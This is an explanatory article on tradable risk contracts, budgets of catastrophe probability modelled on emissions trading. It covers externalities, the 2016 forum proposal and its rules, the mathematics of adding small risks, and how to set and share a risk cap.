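# Tradable risk contracts for coordinating the management of catastrophic risk

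## The coordination problem and the risk-contract proposal

A risk contract is a tradable right to cause up to a stated, very small probability of catastrophe, together with the duty to stay within it. Its holder has a risk budget, an amount of probability that shrinks with every dangerous action. The budgets add up to a cap, the total probability of catastrophe that the scheme allows. An agent whose plans exceed its budget can buy more from an agent that needs less. This lets many agents decide independently and still stay within the cap.

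The term "risk contracts" comes from *Risk Contracts* (2016), a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. More detailed technical work used other names: risk markets in multi-agent planning, risk tokens for access to secret documents, and the probability budget that spacefaring nations once shared for the risk of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth.

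### Why each agent takes too much risk

The contracts are meant to correct an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) takes its main case from virology. In 2012 several research groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. Most victims of such a pandemic would have had no say in the experiments, and economic theory predicts that people in the researchers' position will take more risk than is best for society.

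In a smaller accident in 2007, badly maintained drainage at Pirbright in England caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of the animals, farmers lost business, and consumers paid more for food.

The problem remains even when the catastrophe would kill the agent who risks it, because that agent still counts only one person's share of the loss. Suppose an action adds a probability *p* of a disaster in which each of *N* people loses something worth *L* to them. A self-interested agent who gains *b* from the action goes ahead when *b* > *pL*, but the group as a whole comes out ahead only when *b* > *pNL*. With invented values of *p* = 1/1000, *L* = $10 million and *N* = 8 billion, the agent goes ahead for any gain above $10,000, although the gain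 would have to exceed $80 trillion for the group to come out ahead.

The proposal's own example is of this kind. A commenter under *Risk Contracts* argued that budgets are the wrong tool because an agent already behaves correctly if it takes a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, as people do when they drive to a cinema instead of watching a film at home. The post's author replied that this fails when many agents cannot easily coordinate, since each human might find it reasonable to run a 1/1000 risk of destroying the world for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people each take such a risk once, independently, the chance that the world survives is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If ten thousand people do, it is about 1 in 22,000.

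None of these people needs to do anything that looks reckless on its own. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith compares AI deployment to emissions, because a single decision to deploy a system may hardly raise the chance of disaster, but the small risks from many uncoordinated systems can accumulate into one. Prevention has a similar problem. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, treats the survival of the species as a global public good in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. A country that pays for safer laboratories lowers the risk for every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Future generations have the most to lose, but they cannot vote or buy protection.

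Competition can worsen the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy a technology (artificial general intelligence is the main application). The winner gets a large prize and the runner-up gets almost nothing. If the deployment goes wrong, each player loses *D*, so society loses 2*D* while each player counts only *D*. This is the *N* = 2 case of the inequality above, and even players who fully count their own ruin deploy too early.

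Tan also derives a stronger result. A player suffers the loss *D* whether it goes first or second, so *D* cancels out when the player compares the two. A bigger catastrophe therefore doesn't slow the race, but it does widen what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though the expected value, net of the risk, is negative. This result requires a race that is already under way and a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. The undercounting of other people's losses requires neither assumption. Tan contrasts the stronger result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins and a large enough danger does make mutual restraint stable.

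A ban on every action with a non-zero chance of catastrophe would remove the externality but sacrifice a great deal. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argues for stricter limits on risks such as those of particle colliders, but he grants that an experiment may have some probability, not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, of leading to a discovery that greatly benefits future people. According to the 2016 post, almost any calculation would work better than the present habit of treating extinction risk as a taboo.

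Without banning risky activities, a regulator can either set a price for risk or cap the total. Farquhar and colleagues propose setting a price. They would convert the estimated risk of a research project into money and add it to the cost of the grant, through either compulsory liability insurance or a charge set by a central body. The total amount of risk would then depend on how much funders were willing to pay for. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the costs of the worst outcomes, such as a global pandemic, would be too big even for a reinsurer. Under a cap, the regulator fixes the total amount of risk and lets the market set the price.

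### How cap-and-trade works

Economists worked out the capped version for pollution. *Emissions Trading*, a set of teaching slides (Mehling and Gardiner 2026), traces it to John Dales, who in 1968 proposed a limit on pollution and a market in the rights to pollute within it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs several such programs, explains the mechanism in *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*. The government sets a cap, then gives away or auctions allowances, each covering a fixed quantity of pollution. In the EPA's Acid Rain Program, one allowance covers one ton of sulfur dioxide. A power plant can use an allowance, sell it or save it for later, but at the end of each period it must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions. For each ton it is short, a plant in the Acid Rain Program gives up one future allowance and pays a penalty.

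Trade changes which firms cut emissions, and therefore what the cuts cost, but not total emissions. Mehling and Gardiner's webinar includes a classroom game in which one firm, with modern equipment, can avoid a ton of emissions for $3, and another, with old plants, for $14. In an example with those costs and invented quantities, each firm emits 10 tons and the regulator wants to halve the total from 20 tons to 10.

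If the regulator orders each firm to cut 5 tons, the modern firm spends $15 and the old one $70, for a total of $85. If the regulator instead gives each firm 5 allowances and permits trade, the modern firm can cut all 10 tons for $30 and sell its 5 allowances to the old firm, which then cuts nothing. Both firms benefit at any price between $3 and $14 per allowance. At $8, the old firm pays $40 instead of $70, and the modern firm gains $10 instead of losing $15. Total emissions are 10 tons either way, but with trading the cut costs $30 instead of $85.

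Actual savings are smaller. According to studies that Mehling and Gardiner cite, trading in the US sulfur dioxide program reduced compliance costs by 13 to 50 percent compared with direct regulation. Governments have still adopted the general approach. By 2026, 87 carbon pricing instruments, including carbon taxes, covered 29 percent of global emissions.

The price also lets people far from the regulator make sensible decisions about details, which matters a good deal for the step from pollution to risk. The forum post *Secondary Risk Markets* gives the example of a rocket launch whose failure would do a billion dollars of damage, so that each one-in-a-million chance of failure costs a thousand dollars. A $5,000 safeguard is then worth buying if it lowers the chance of failure by six in a million, but not if it lowers it by only four in a million. The engineer can make that choice knowing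 the price and the effect of the safeguard, without knowing anything about the rest of the economy.

All of this depends on measurement. *Allowance Trading Basics*, an archived EPA page, lists accurate tracking of all emissions among the key features of a cap-and-trade program, and power plants can do this with continuous monitors. No such monitor exists for the probability of a catastrophe, as commenters on the 2016 post quickly pointed out.

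### The 2016 post and its five rules

A writer using the name SquirrelInHell posted the idea on September 30, 2016, with the subtitle "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World". Timestamps at the top and bottom of the post indicate that it took about 35 minutes to write. The list of recent posts on the page of MrMind's *Open thread, Oct. 03* (2016) shows it with 4 points and 34 comments, compared with 144 points for an introduction to superintelligence from ten days earlier. The post contains no formal model or proofs, and SquirrelInHell offered the rules as an illustration that others would have to specify more clearly.

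Risk contracts are modeled on carbon permits, but they would limit the probability of global disaster instead of carbon dioxide emissions. People could trade the contracts freely, and the total risk would stay within a global norm "as long as everyone plays along with the rules". Someone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough risk budget.

The holder of a contract accepts five rules, here in paraphrase:

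1. The holder starts with a budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², a five-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world, keeps track of it, and does everything possible to keep it from falling below zero.
2. For each action, or each set of correlated actions, the holder subtracts the probability that it destroys the world. Plain subtraction will do unless the correlation between actions is very high.
3. Before passing budget to an agent who will decide independently, the holder pays out of its own budget for the probability that this agent will break the terms. The holder uses conservative estimates, and refuses the deal if the payment would exceed the budget.
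4. Any breach of a risk contract counts against the budget as if it had destroyed the world.
5. Whoever creates a new intelligent agent transfers some budget to it, under the same rules.

The risk charge is the amount that rule 2 subtracts for one action. Subtraction is a simplification. One commenter criticized it using the example of repeated Russian roulette, and the author replied that the error is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

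Rules 3 and 4 go beyond anything in an emissions market. A power plant that sells an allowance has no reason to care whether the buyer is honest, because the regulator deals with cheats. Under a risk contract, the seller is responsible for the buyer's compliance. Rule 4 makes this possible by measuring cheating and destruction in the same unit, so a one-in-a-trillion chance that a buyer breaks the terms counts the same as a one-in-a-trillion chance that an experiment ends the world. This is severe, because most breaches would destroy nothing, and it makes an unreliable trading partner very expensive.

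Without rule 5, an agent could stay within its own budget by building a second agent that has no budget and leaving the dangerous work to it. SquirrelInHell was thinking of AI systems that build other AI systems, and considered this case special because the builder has some real control over whether the new agent will keep the contract. The post also suggests more ordinary uses, such as risk management in a company or a government.

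### One agent's ledger

The following example illustrates the rules with invented figures, where one unit is a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of destroying the world. Two laboratories start with 5.0 units each. The first wants to run two experiments and estimates their risk charges at 2.0 and 4.0 units. After the first experiment it has 3.0 units left, too few for the second, so it buys 1.5 units from the other laboratory. The seller estimates the probability that the buyer will break the terms at 0.5 units and deducts that charge from its own balance before the transfer.

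| Step | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Used up in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| First experiment, charge 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Seller pays 0.5 for the buyer's possible breach | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Transfer of 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Second experiment, charge 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Every row adds up to 10.0, the cap for the pair. The purchase moved room for risk from one laboratory to the other and created none. It even destroyed a little, because the seller's charge of 0.5 bought nobody an experiment. (A real charge would be far larger. No human institution is so reliable that the chance of its breaking an agreement is half a trillionth.)

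The seller has the same motive as the modern firm in the pollution example. It may have no dangerous projects, or it may be able to make its projects safer for less money than the buyer would have to spend. In the comments, the author described a budget mainly as a way of working out how many safeguards to build. Suppose that a computer fault would lead to disaster with probability 8 units, and that each added checking module halves this figure. A laboratory with 1 unit left in its budget then needs three modules. If a fourth module costs less than the market pays for half a unit, the laboratory should build it and sell the half unit it saves. The price of risk is what an agent must give up for one more unit of budget, and it guides such choices as the thousand-dollar price guides the rocket engineer's.

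The author, who claimed no expertise on rockets, believed that rocket designers already calculate like this when they decide how many duplicates of an electronic component to carry. The calculation doesn't require the exact risk, only a sound upper bound on it.

### An internal currency

Several readers thought the contracts were a kind of bet, and one offered to bet at any odds that humanity would still exist in ten years. SquirrelInHell replied that a reader who saw a connection to betting had misunderstood the idea, and described risk contracts as "an internal currency of decision making" for situations where several agents act independently or new agents come into being.

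Another commenter then asked what a currency could be internal to if the agents act independently. The author replied that it is internal to the decision-making process. Among humans, that process is spread across many individuals, but it sometimes makes sense to think of it, in the abstract, as a single process.

For example, a company's directors decide how much risk the whole firm will take and divide that amount among the departments. The departments then make their own decisions and may trade units of risk with one another, but every unit they use comes from the total the directors set. These units are money in a narrow sense, since they can buy only permission to take risks. Emission allowances are money in the same sense, and the EPA also calls them the currency of its programs.

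The author's answer works for a company, or for an engineer who builds a family of machines. It is much less convincing for humanity, which has made no joint decision about the total risk. Strangers with conflicting aims would still have the incentives that created the problem, even with a ledger. Power plants regulated by the EPA buy allowances because they face a penalty if they don't. The 2016 post names no enforcer and relies on everyone cooperating, but the losing side in a race like Tan's has a strong reason not to. Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. Liability makes players pay for choosing unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize makes second place bearable. A system of risk contracts among rivals would need similar incentives.

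### Why a risk contract is not a bet

A person who bets on extinction cannot collect after winning, so they have to take the money in advance. This makes the bet a loan that they repay only if the world survives. Commenters under the 2016 post raised this well-known defect through a joke. One responded to the offer of a wager by asking for $1,000 immediately and promising to pay back $1,000.01 in ten years. Someone objected that this was a loan, which was the point of the joke.

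Prediction markets, where people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens, have the same problem. *Secondary Risk Markets* notes that people who bet on everyone dying would never receive their winnings. A risk contract avoids this because it pays nothing when the catastrophe happens. The holder's whole benefit is permission to act, which they receive beforehand.

Prices also mean different things in the two systems. The price of a claim in a prediction market is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event, whereas the price of a risk contract reflects demand for dangerous activities under a fixed cap. It can double when a profitable new technology appears, even if nobody's opinion of the danger has changed. *Secondary Risk Markets* raises a related worry about a simpler scheme in which companies bid for permits to carry out one of three AI training runs a year. The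 permits would go to the companies that expect the most profit from success, rather than those the group thinks are least likely to fail. To the extent that the probability estimates are accurate, risk contracts lessen that problem, because developers pay for the probability of catastrophe rather than for each training run, and a careful developer needs fewer units than a careless one.

Insurers use "tradable risk" in another sense. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds and suggests a version for AI developers. Investors in these bonds earn a high yield and in return absorb the losses if a defined disaster occurs. The bonds transfer losses after the disaster but do not cap its probability, and the investors can pay only if they survive it.

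## Adding up small probabilities

A currency needs a unit whose amounts add up. If one laboratory spends $2 million and another spends $4 million, together they have spent $6 million, whatever they bought. Risk contracts treat the chance of destroying the world in the same way, but probabilities do not add up exactly like money. Two coin tosses, each with a 1/2 chance of heads, give a 3/4 chance of at least one head, rather than the sum of 1. Probability can serve as a unit of account only if the sum is close to the true total risk, or at least overstates it.

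### Why subtraction is usually safe

Boole's inequality, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole, settles which side they fall on. For any events A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ,

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

In words, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The left side counts each possible future once if any of the events happens in it, while the right side counts it once for every event that happens. With the two coins, the future with two heads counts twice on the right, so the sum exceeds the true figure by 1/4. The inequality holds however the events are related, and it also holds for an infinite list of them.

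For a risk contract, each event is the destruction of the world by one particular action. If no charge is too low and the charges add up to no more than the cap, the chance that any of the actions destroys the world cannot exceed the cap. Nobody has to work out whether the risks are correlated, which is useful because the agents decide separately and may know little about one another.

The sum is safe, but it can be too strict. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) measures how much of the allowed risk goes unused. Its planning program for aircraft and spacecraft uses Boole's inequality to divide one limit on the chance of failure among many constraints, such as staying clear of each obstacle. If no two failures can occur together, the sum is exact. If the failures are independent, the unused part is roughly the square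 of the limit, so a limit of 1 percent permits a true risk of about 0.99 percent. If all *N* failures always occur together, (*N* − 1)/*N* of the limit goes unused, or 90 percent of it for ten constraints. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the first case, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another.

### The Russian roulette objection

One commenter under the 2016 post thought subtraction was the wrong operation. Suppose someone with a risk budget of 1 plays Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver and spins the cylinder before every pull. Each pull uses 1/6 of the budget, so the budget runs out after six. A seventh would bring the total to 7/6, which is not a possible probability. The true chance of dying in seven pulls is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 percent. A player who declares the seven pulls as a single event therefore uses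 only about 72 percent of the budget.

The commenter was right that subtraction charges for each later risk as if it came first. The second pull can kill only a player who survived the first, so its chance of being fatal, seen from the start, is 5/6 × 1/6, or 5/36. The chances shrink with each pull, and all seven add up to 72 percent. In the same exchange, SquirrelInHell described a charge as the fraction of possible futures that an action spoils. Read literally, this description leads to the shrinking charges, but an agent would then pay less for the same experiment simply because others had risked catastrophe before it.

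The commenter also complained that the charge depends on how the player describes the pulls. The rules let a holder count a set of correlated actions as one item, and by Boole's inequality the charge for the group is never more than the sum of the separate charges. Holders would therefore group whatever they could. The cap would still hold, but two holders could face different charges for identical conduct.

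SquirrelInHell replied that the effect is negligible when the probabilities are small. For independent actions whose charges add up to *S*, the sum overstates the true risk by at most *S*²/2. With a budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², the overstatement is about 10⁻²³. But small individual risks can add up to a large total. For the thousand people who each run a 1/1000 risk, *S* is 1, while the true chance of destruction is about 63 percent. The reply therefore holds as long as the cap for everyone together is small. At a cap of 1 percent, the overstatement is at most 0.005 percentage points.

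### A logarithmic unit

The holder can remove the discrepancy for independent actions, however large their risks, by counting each action as −ln(1 − *p*) instead of *p*. The chance of surviving several such actions is the product of the chances of surviving each one, (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. One pull of the revolver then counts as −ln(5/6), or about 0.182.

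| Pulls | Sum of the chances | True chance of death | Logarithmic charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.421 | 0.547 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.094 |
| 7 | 1.167 | 0.721 | 1.276 |

The total charge for seven pulls is 1.276 however the player groups them. Treating them as a single event with a 72.1 percent chance of death gives a charge of −ln(0.279), which is also 1.276.

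The cap needs the same conversion, so a cap of *C* becomes −ln(1 − *C*). A cap of 70 percent, for example, becomes 1.204, which allows six pulls, with a true risk of 66.5 percent. Plain subtraction would stop the player after four, with a true risk of 52 percent. An action that is certain to destroy the world has an infinite value in this unit, so no finite budget can cover it. The conversion hardly changes small risks, because −ln(1 − *p*) is *p* + *p*²/2 plus smaller terms. A one-in-a-trillion risk is one trillionth in either unit, to about twelve digits.

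Statisticians routinely use this conversion. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a plan for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, converts a probability *p* over a time *t* into a constant rate with *r* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*. Actuaries similarly add up the force of mortality, the death rate at a given instant, over a span of years and convert the total into a chance of surviving the span.

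The logarithmic unit gives up part of the protection that Boole's inequality provides. Suppose exactly one of two boxes contains a bomb that explodes when the box is opened. Opening either box carries a 1/2 chance of an explosion, and opening both makes one certain. Plain addition correctly gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but two logarithmic charges of 0.693 add up to 1.386, which corresponds to a risk of only 75 percent. The logarithmic sum is always exact if it uses conditional chances, in this case the chance that the second box explodes given that the first was empty. But to calculate these, each agent must know what the others have already done and how their risks relate to its own. Subtracting plain probabilities from the cap requires no such knowledge. It is also almost exact for independent risks when the whole cap is tiny, so it is probably the better choice for the contracts.

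### Whether survival refills the budget

The same commenter argued that a risk budget should replenish itself. Someone who plans on Thursday to drive to a cinema on Friday takes on, say, a 10⁻⁷ chance of dying. By Saturday they know that they came home unharmed, so they again have their whole budget to allocate. SquirrelInHell answered that the budget does not refill.

Decision theorists have disagreed about whether a risk that caused no harm should affect later choices. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, describe the two sides. Peter Hammond defended a principle he called consequentialism, by which the best choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected it. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he held that some agents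 regard a risk they have borne without harm as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant.

Hammond proved that an agent who follows consequentialism, and whose choices also fit a single consistent and continuous ranking of gambles, must maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A fixed cap on risk conflicts with this, because an expected-utility maximizer would accept a tiny extra risk for a large enough gain, while a contract holder who has used up their risk budget must refuse it whatever the gain. To stay within the cap, the holder must therefore take past risks into account, as Machina allows.

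The commenter seems to be right about a single person deciding how often to go to the cinema. Gul and Lantto themselves propose a compromise in which an unrealized risk may change later behavior only if it changed the options that remain, and this person can still go to the cinema on Saturday. Holders of risk contracts differ because they have made one another a promise about a whole period, before anyone knows how the gambles will turn out. Refilling the budgets after each success would make that promise meaningless, because the budgets would refill in every future where anyone is left to use them.

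The limit on the total therefore depends on whether the budget is a lifetime stock or an allowance renewed each period. With an allowance of *c* per period for *n* periods, the chance of catastrophe can reach 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. A limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, renewed for a million years, permits a chance of about 63 percent, while a stock of 10⁻⁶ for the whole period permits one in a million. Yearly allowances cause less trouble for sulfur dioxide, which leaves the air within days, so emissions do not accumulate from year to year.

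Apple set a renewable budget of this kind for privacy loss, which also adds up. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to data so that reports reveal little about any one user. Its privacy budget, written ε, measures how much taking part can raise a user's risk, and the total loss from several reports is at most the sum of their separate losses. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered Apple's software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each item of data had an ε of only 1 or 2, but the system permitted a total of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data, including emojis and newly typed words, and renewed this budget daily. A user's total loss could reach 480 after a month, and the system set no limit over the life of the computer.

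Tang and colleagues urged Apple to set meaningful daily and lifetime limits for each device. A later paper, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), notes that after just a few days the accumulated budget was too large to give any meaningful guarantee. It argues that the exact size of a budget matters less than what the budget covers and how long the guarantee lasts.

The philosopher Toby Ord takes the same view of humanity's survival. In a passage of *The Precipice* quoted in the forum post *what is existential security*, he calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and describes this budget as a non-renewable resource. He calculates that at a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has survived so far.

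A regular risk allowance can stay within a lifetime limit if it shrinks fast enough. Ord's example starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent. Over an endless future, these risks add up to 10 percent, and the actual chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. *what is existential security* adds that a constant risk can also stay within a limit if it is extremely small and the future has an end. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year for a trillion years comes to about 1 percent. An annual risk budget therefore needs an end date or a schedule of cuts before anyone can calculate the total risk it permits.

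### Projects that are dangerous together

So far each action has had its own probability of causing a catastrophe, but this assumption fails when projects interact. Suppose one laboratory wants to release a self-copying machine that can run only on a rare fuel, and another wants to make that fuel common. Either project alone adds 10⁻⁹ to the chance of catastrophe, but together they add 10⁻⁶. If each laboratory honestly assesses its own project and ignores the other, they record a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹, when the true risk is 500 times as high.

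Boole's inequality still holds, but it applies to the chances when both projects go ahead. Each laboratory measured its chance as if its project were the only one. This error is more dangerous than the roulette discrepancy because it makes the charges too low and remains even when the probabilities are small.

One remedy is to charge each project for the risk it adds to whatever is already running. The first laboratory pays for a risk of 10⁻⁹, and the second pays for the remaining 9.99 × 10⁻⁷. The total is right, and the second laboratory takes account of the full effect of its decision. But it pays 999 times as much as the first only because it started later, even though both projects are equally necessary to the combined risk. Laboratories would race to start first, even with projects of little value. The second laboratory can pay the first to withdraw if the first project is easy to stop,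 but the release of a self-copying machine is harder to undo.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, removes the advantage of moving first. It averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could have arrived. There are only two orders here, so each laboratory's share is (10⁻⁹ + 9.99 × 10⁻⁷)/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The shares again add up to the correct total.

This equal split weakens the incentive to avoid adding risk when a laboratory decides whether to proceed, although it looks fairer. At a price of $1,000 for each 10⁻⁹ of risk, the second laboratory adds risk worth $999,000 but pays only $500,000. If its project is worth $700,000, it will go ahead, even though the added risk costs more than the project is worth. The first laboratory, which had paid $1,000, now owes another $499,000 for a decision it did not make. It may not have enough budget left, and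 its machine is already loose. To be safe, it would have to keep a reserve to cover decisions by laboratories it has never heard of.

No fixed charge per action can avoid these difficulties. Suppose the two projects are charged *a* and *b*. For the total to be right when either project runs alone, *a* and *b* must each be 10⁻⁹, but for it to be right when both run, they must add up to 10⁻⁶. Charging 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each would keep the total safe in every case, but a laboratory working alone would then pay 500 times too much.

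Fixed charges give the right total only if the risk of every combination of projects equals the sum of the separate risks. Otherwise the charge has to depend on the combination, and twenty projects can form more than a million combinations. Most of them will involve no interaction worth recording, but somebody has to find the ones that do. A company's directors can ask all their departments what they are working on, but rival laboratories that keep their projects secret have nobody to do this, so they lose part of the independence the contracts were supposed to give them.

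### Risks with a common cause

The opposite error arises when many risks have the same source. Suppose a hundred laboratories rely on one safety argument, which has a 10⁻⁹ chance of being wrong, and any of their experiments would destroy the world if it were wrong. Each laboratory deducts 10⁻⁹, so the deductions add up to 10⁻⁷. The true chance of catastrophe is still 10⁻⁹, because the experiments are all safe unless the shared argument is wrong, in which case the first one destroys the world. This is the worst case that Ono and colleagues describe, in which 99 percent of the limit is wasted. SquirrelInHell's second rule makes an exception for such cases.

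Overcounting does not endanger anyone, but it blocks useful work and hides a difference in safety between designs. If the hundred laboratories used a hundred unrelated safety arguments, each with its own 10⁻⁹ chance of being wrong, the true risk would be about 10⁻⁷. The shared argument makes them a hundred times safer, yet plain subtraction deducts the same total either way. Because the world can end only once, it is better for the fatal errors to fall in the same few possible futures, whereas investors usually want their risks to be as unrelated as possible. But for smaller disasters whose damage adds up, such as local outbreaks, a shared flaw could make all of them happen at once.

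Charging once for the common cause and separately for each laboratory's own risk would be more accurate. If 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of each laboratory's risk comes from the shared argument and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from its own equipment, the hundred laboratories together run a risk of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of what simple addition gives. The laboratories must then divide the shared charge. If the first laboratory pays all of it, each has a reason to wait for another to start. An equal split avoids this, but each laboratory's share changes whenever another joins.

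When safeguards can fail from a common cause, ignoring that cause makes the risk estimate too low rather than too high. In the earlier example, three checking modules lower a computer's risk from 8 units to 1, but only if they fail independently. If they always miss the same faults, the second and third do not reduce the risk further, and it stays at 4 units. A laboratory with 1 unit left in its budget would then run four times the risk it had paid for.

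## Setting the total and sharing it out

Adding the risks correctly keeps everyone within the cap, but doesn't establish how large the cap should be. One commenter on *Risk Contracts* asked where the author's suggested budget of 10⁻¹⁵ per person came from. They presumed that a sensible figure would come from weighing costs against benefits, and joked that this one seemed to come from counting fingers. SquirrelInHell answered that the budget is something "which we choose arbitrarily".

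### What the post's numbers imply

The post and its comments contain two different budgets. Rule 1 gives a holder 5 × 10⁻¹², which is 5,000 times the 10⁻¹⁵ that a later comment by the author gives to each human alive in 2016. With about 7.4 billion people alive then, the smaller budget implies a cap of about 7 in a million. The larger one would imply a cap of 3.7 percent if everyone received it.

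Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* combines Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a chance of at least 17 percent that one of these kills 5 billion people or more within 100 years, or about 1.85 percent per decade. These are judgments about events that have never happened. If they are roughly right, the world would use up the larger cap in about twenty years. The smaller cap is about 1/23,000 of the century's risk, so under it governments would have to dismantle their nuclear arsenals before anyone could run an experiment. A real scheme would have to exclude existing dangers or start with a high cap and lower it.

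The cap also depends on how the scheme treats newcomers. Under rule 5, whoever creates an intelligent agent supplies its budget. If this rule applies to parents, births leave the cap unchanged. If every baby instead received a new budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², some 130 million births a year would raise the cap by about 0.065 percentage points annually.

Another approach would borrow a threshold from an established field. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, observes that most fields require very high probabilities of safety even when much less than human survival is at stake. The post compares thresholds in base-10 log odds, where a 0.9999 probability of safety scores about 4. The smaller cap scores 5.1 and the larger only 1.4, so the larger looks lax. But a threshold from another industry reflects what that industry can achieve and how much harm its accidents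 do, so it gives only a rough check.

### Deriving the cap from costs and benefits

Economists value small risks to life by what people will pay to avoid them. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers infer such values from surveys, purchases of products such as bike helmets, and the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

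If each life is valued at $10 million, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a 10⁻¹² chance of losing them all has an expected cost of $80,000, or a thousandth of a cent per person. A 2008 post on the economics site Econlib uses a similar calculation to put the cost of exposing seven billion people to a one-in-a-million risk at $70 billion, and the value of a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating that risk at $70,000.

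With 10⁻¹² again as one unit, the post's starting budget of 5 units permits $400,000 of expected harm, and a budget of 10⁻¹⁵ permits $80. In total, the smaller budget permits about $590 billion of expected harm and the larger about $3 quadrillion, which is more than twenty years of the world's output.

To turn this value into a cap, the regulator must also know the benefits and risks of the projects people want to run. Suppose three laboratories propose projects. The first would bring benefits of $1 billion at a risk of 2,000 units, which is an expected harm of $160 million. The second would bring $300 million at 3,000 units, or $240 million of harm, and the third $500 million at 10,000 units, or $800 million of harm. Only the first two are worth their risk, so the best cap is 5,000 units, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. If twice as many worthwhile projects of similar risk appear next year, the best cap doubles,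 even though the expected harm per unit is the same.

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book, reviewed in *The Big One* (Parson 2007), covers risks that at their worst could end civilization or all life on earth. Posner's valuations depend heavily on the method he used. According to a hostile review in Mises Daily, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive. In a talk covered by Reason, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life and another $300 trillion for suffering. By these figures, losing a third of the US population would cost more than losing everyone on earth, so the extinction figure makes sense only as a deliberately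 low minimum.

The value placed on human extinction can decide whether a risky project is justified. The Harvard Crimson discusses RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, in connection with Posner's book, using a 1-in-10-million chance that the collider kills all 6 billion people within a decade. That comes to 600 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $6 billion, but if extinction is valued at $600 trillion, it is only $60 million. A research program worth $1 billion would justify the risk only under the second valuation.

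Governments also tend to count only the benefits to their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of US precautions costing less than $400 billion, which they assume would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions. With a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion.

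These results imply that one unit of risk costs the United States between about $650 and $1,600, far below the $80,000 it costs the world. A country that based its cap on its own losses would ignore the harm to other countries, which is the externality that risk contracts are supposed to correct. Shulman and Thornley recognize the same problem with spending on precautions. A precaution that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

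| Basis of valuation | Cost of the catastrophe | Cost of one unit (10⁻¹²) |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's figure for extinction | $600 trillion | $600 |
| American lives only, cautious assumptions | $646 trillion | about $650 |
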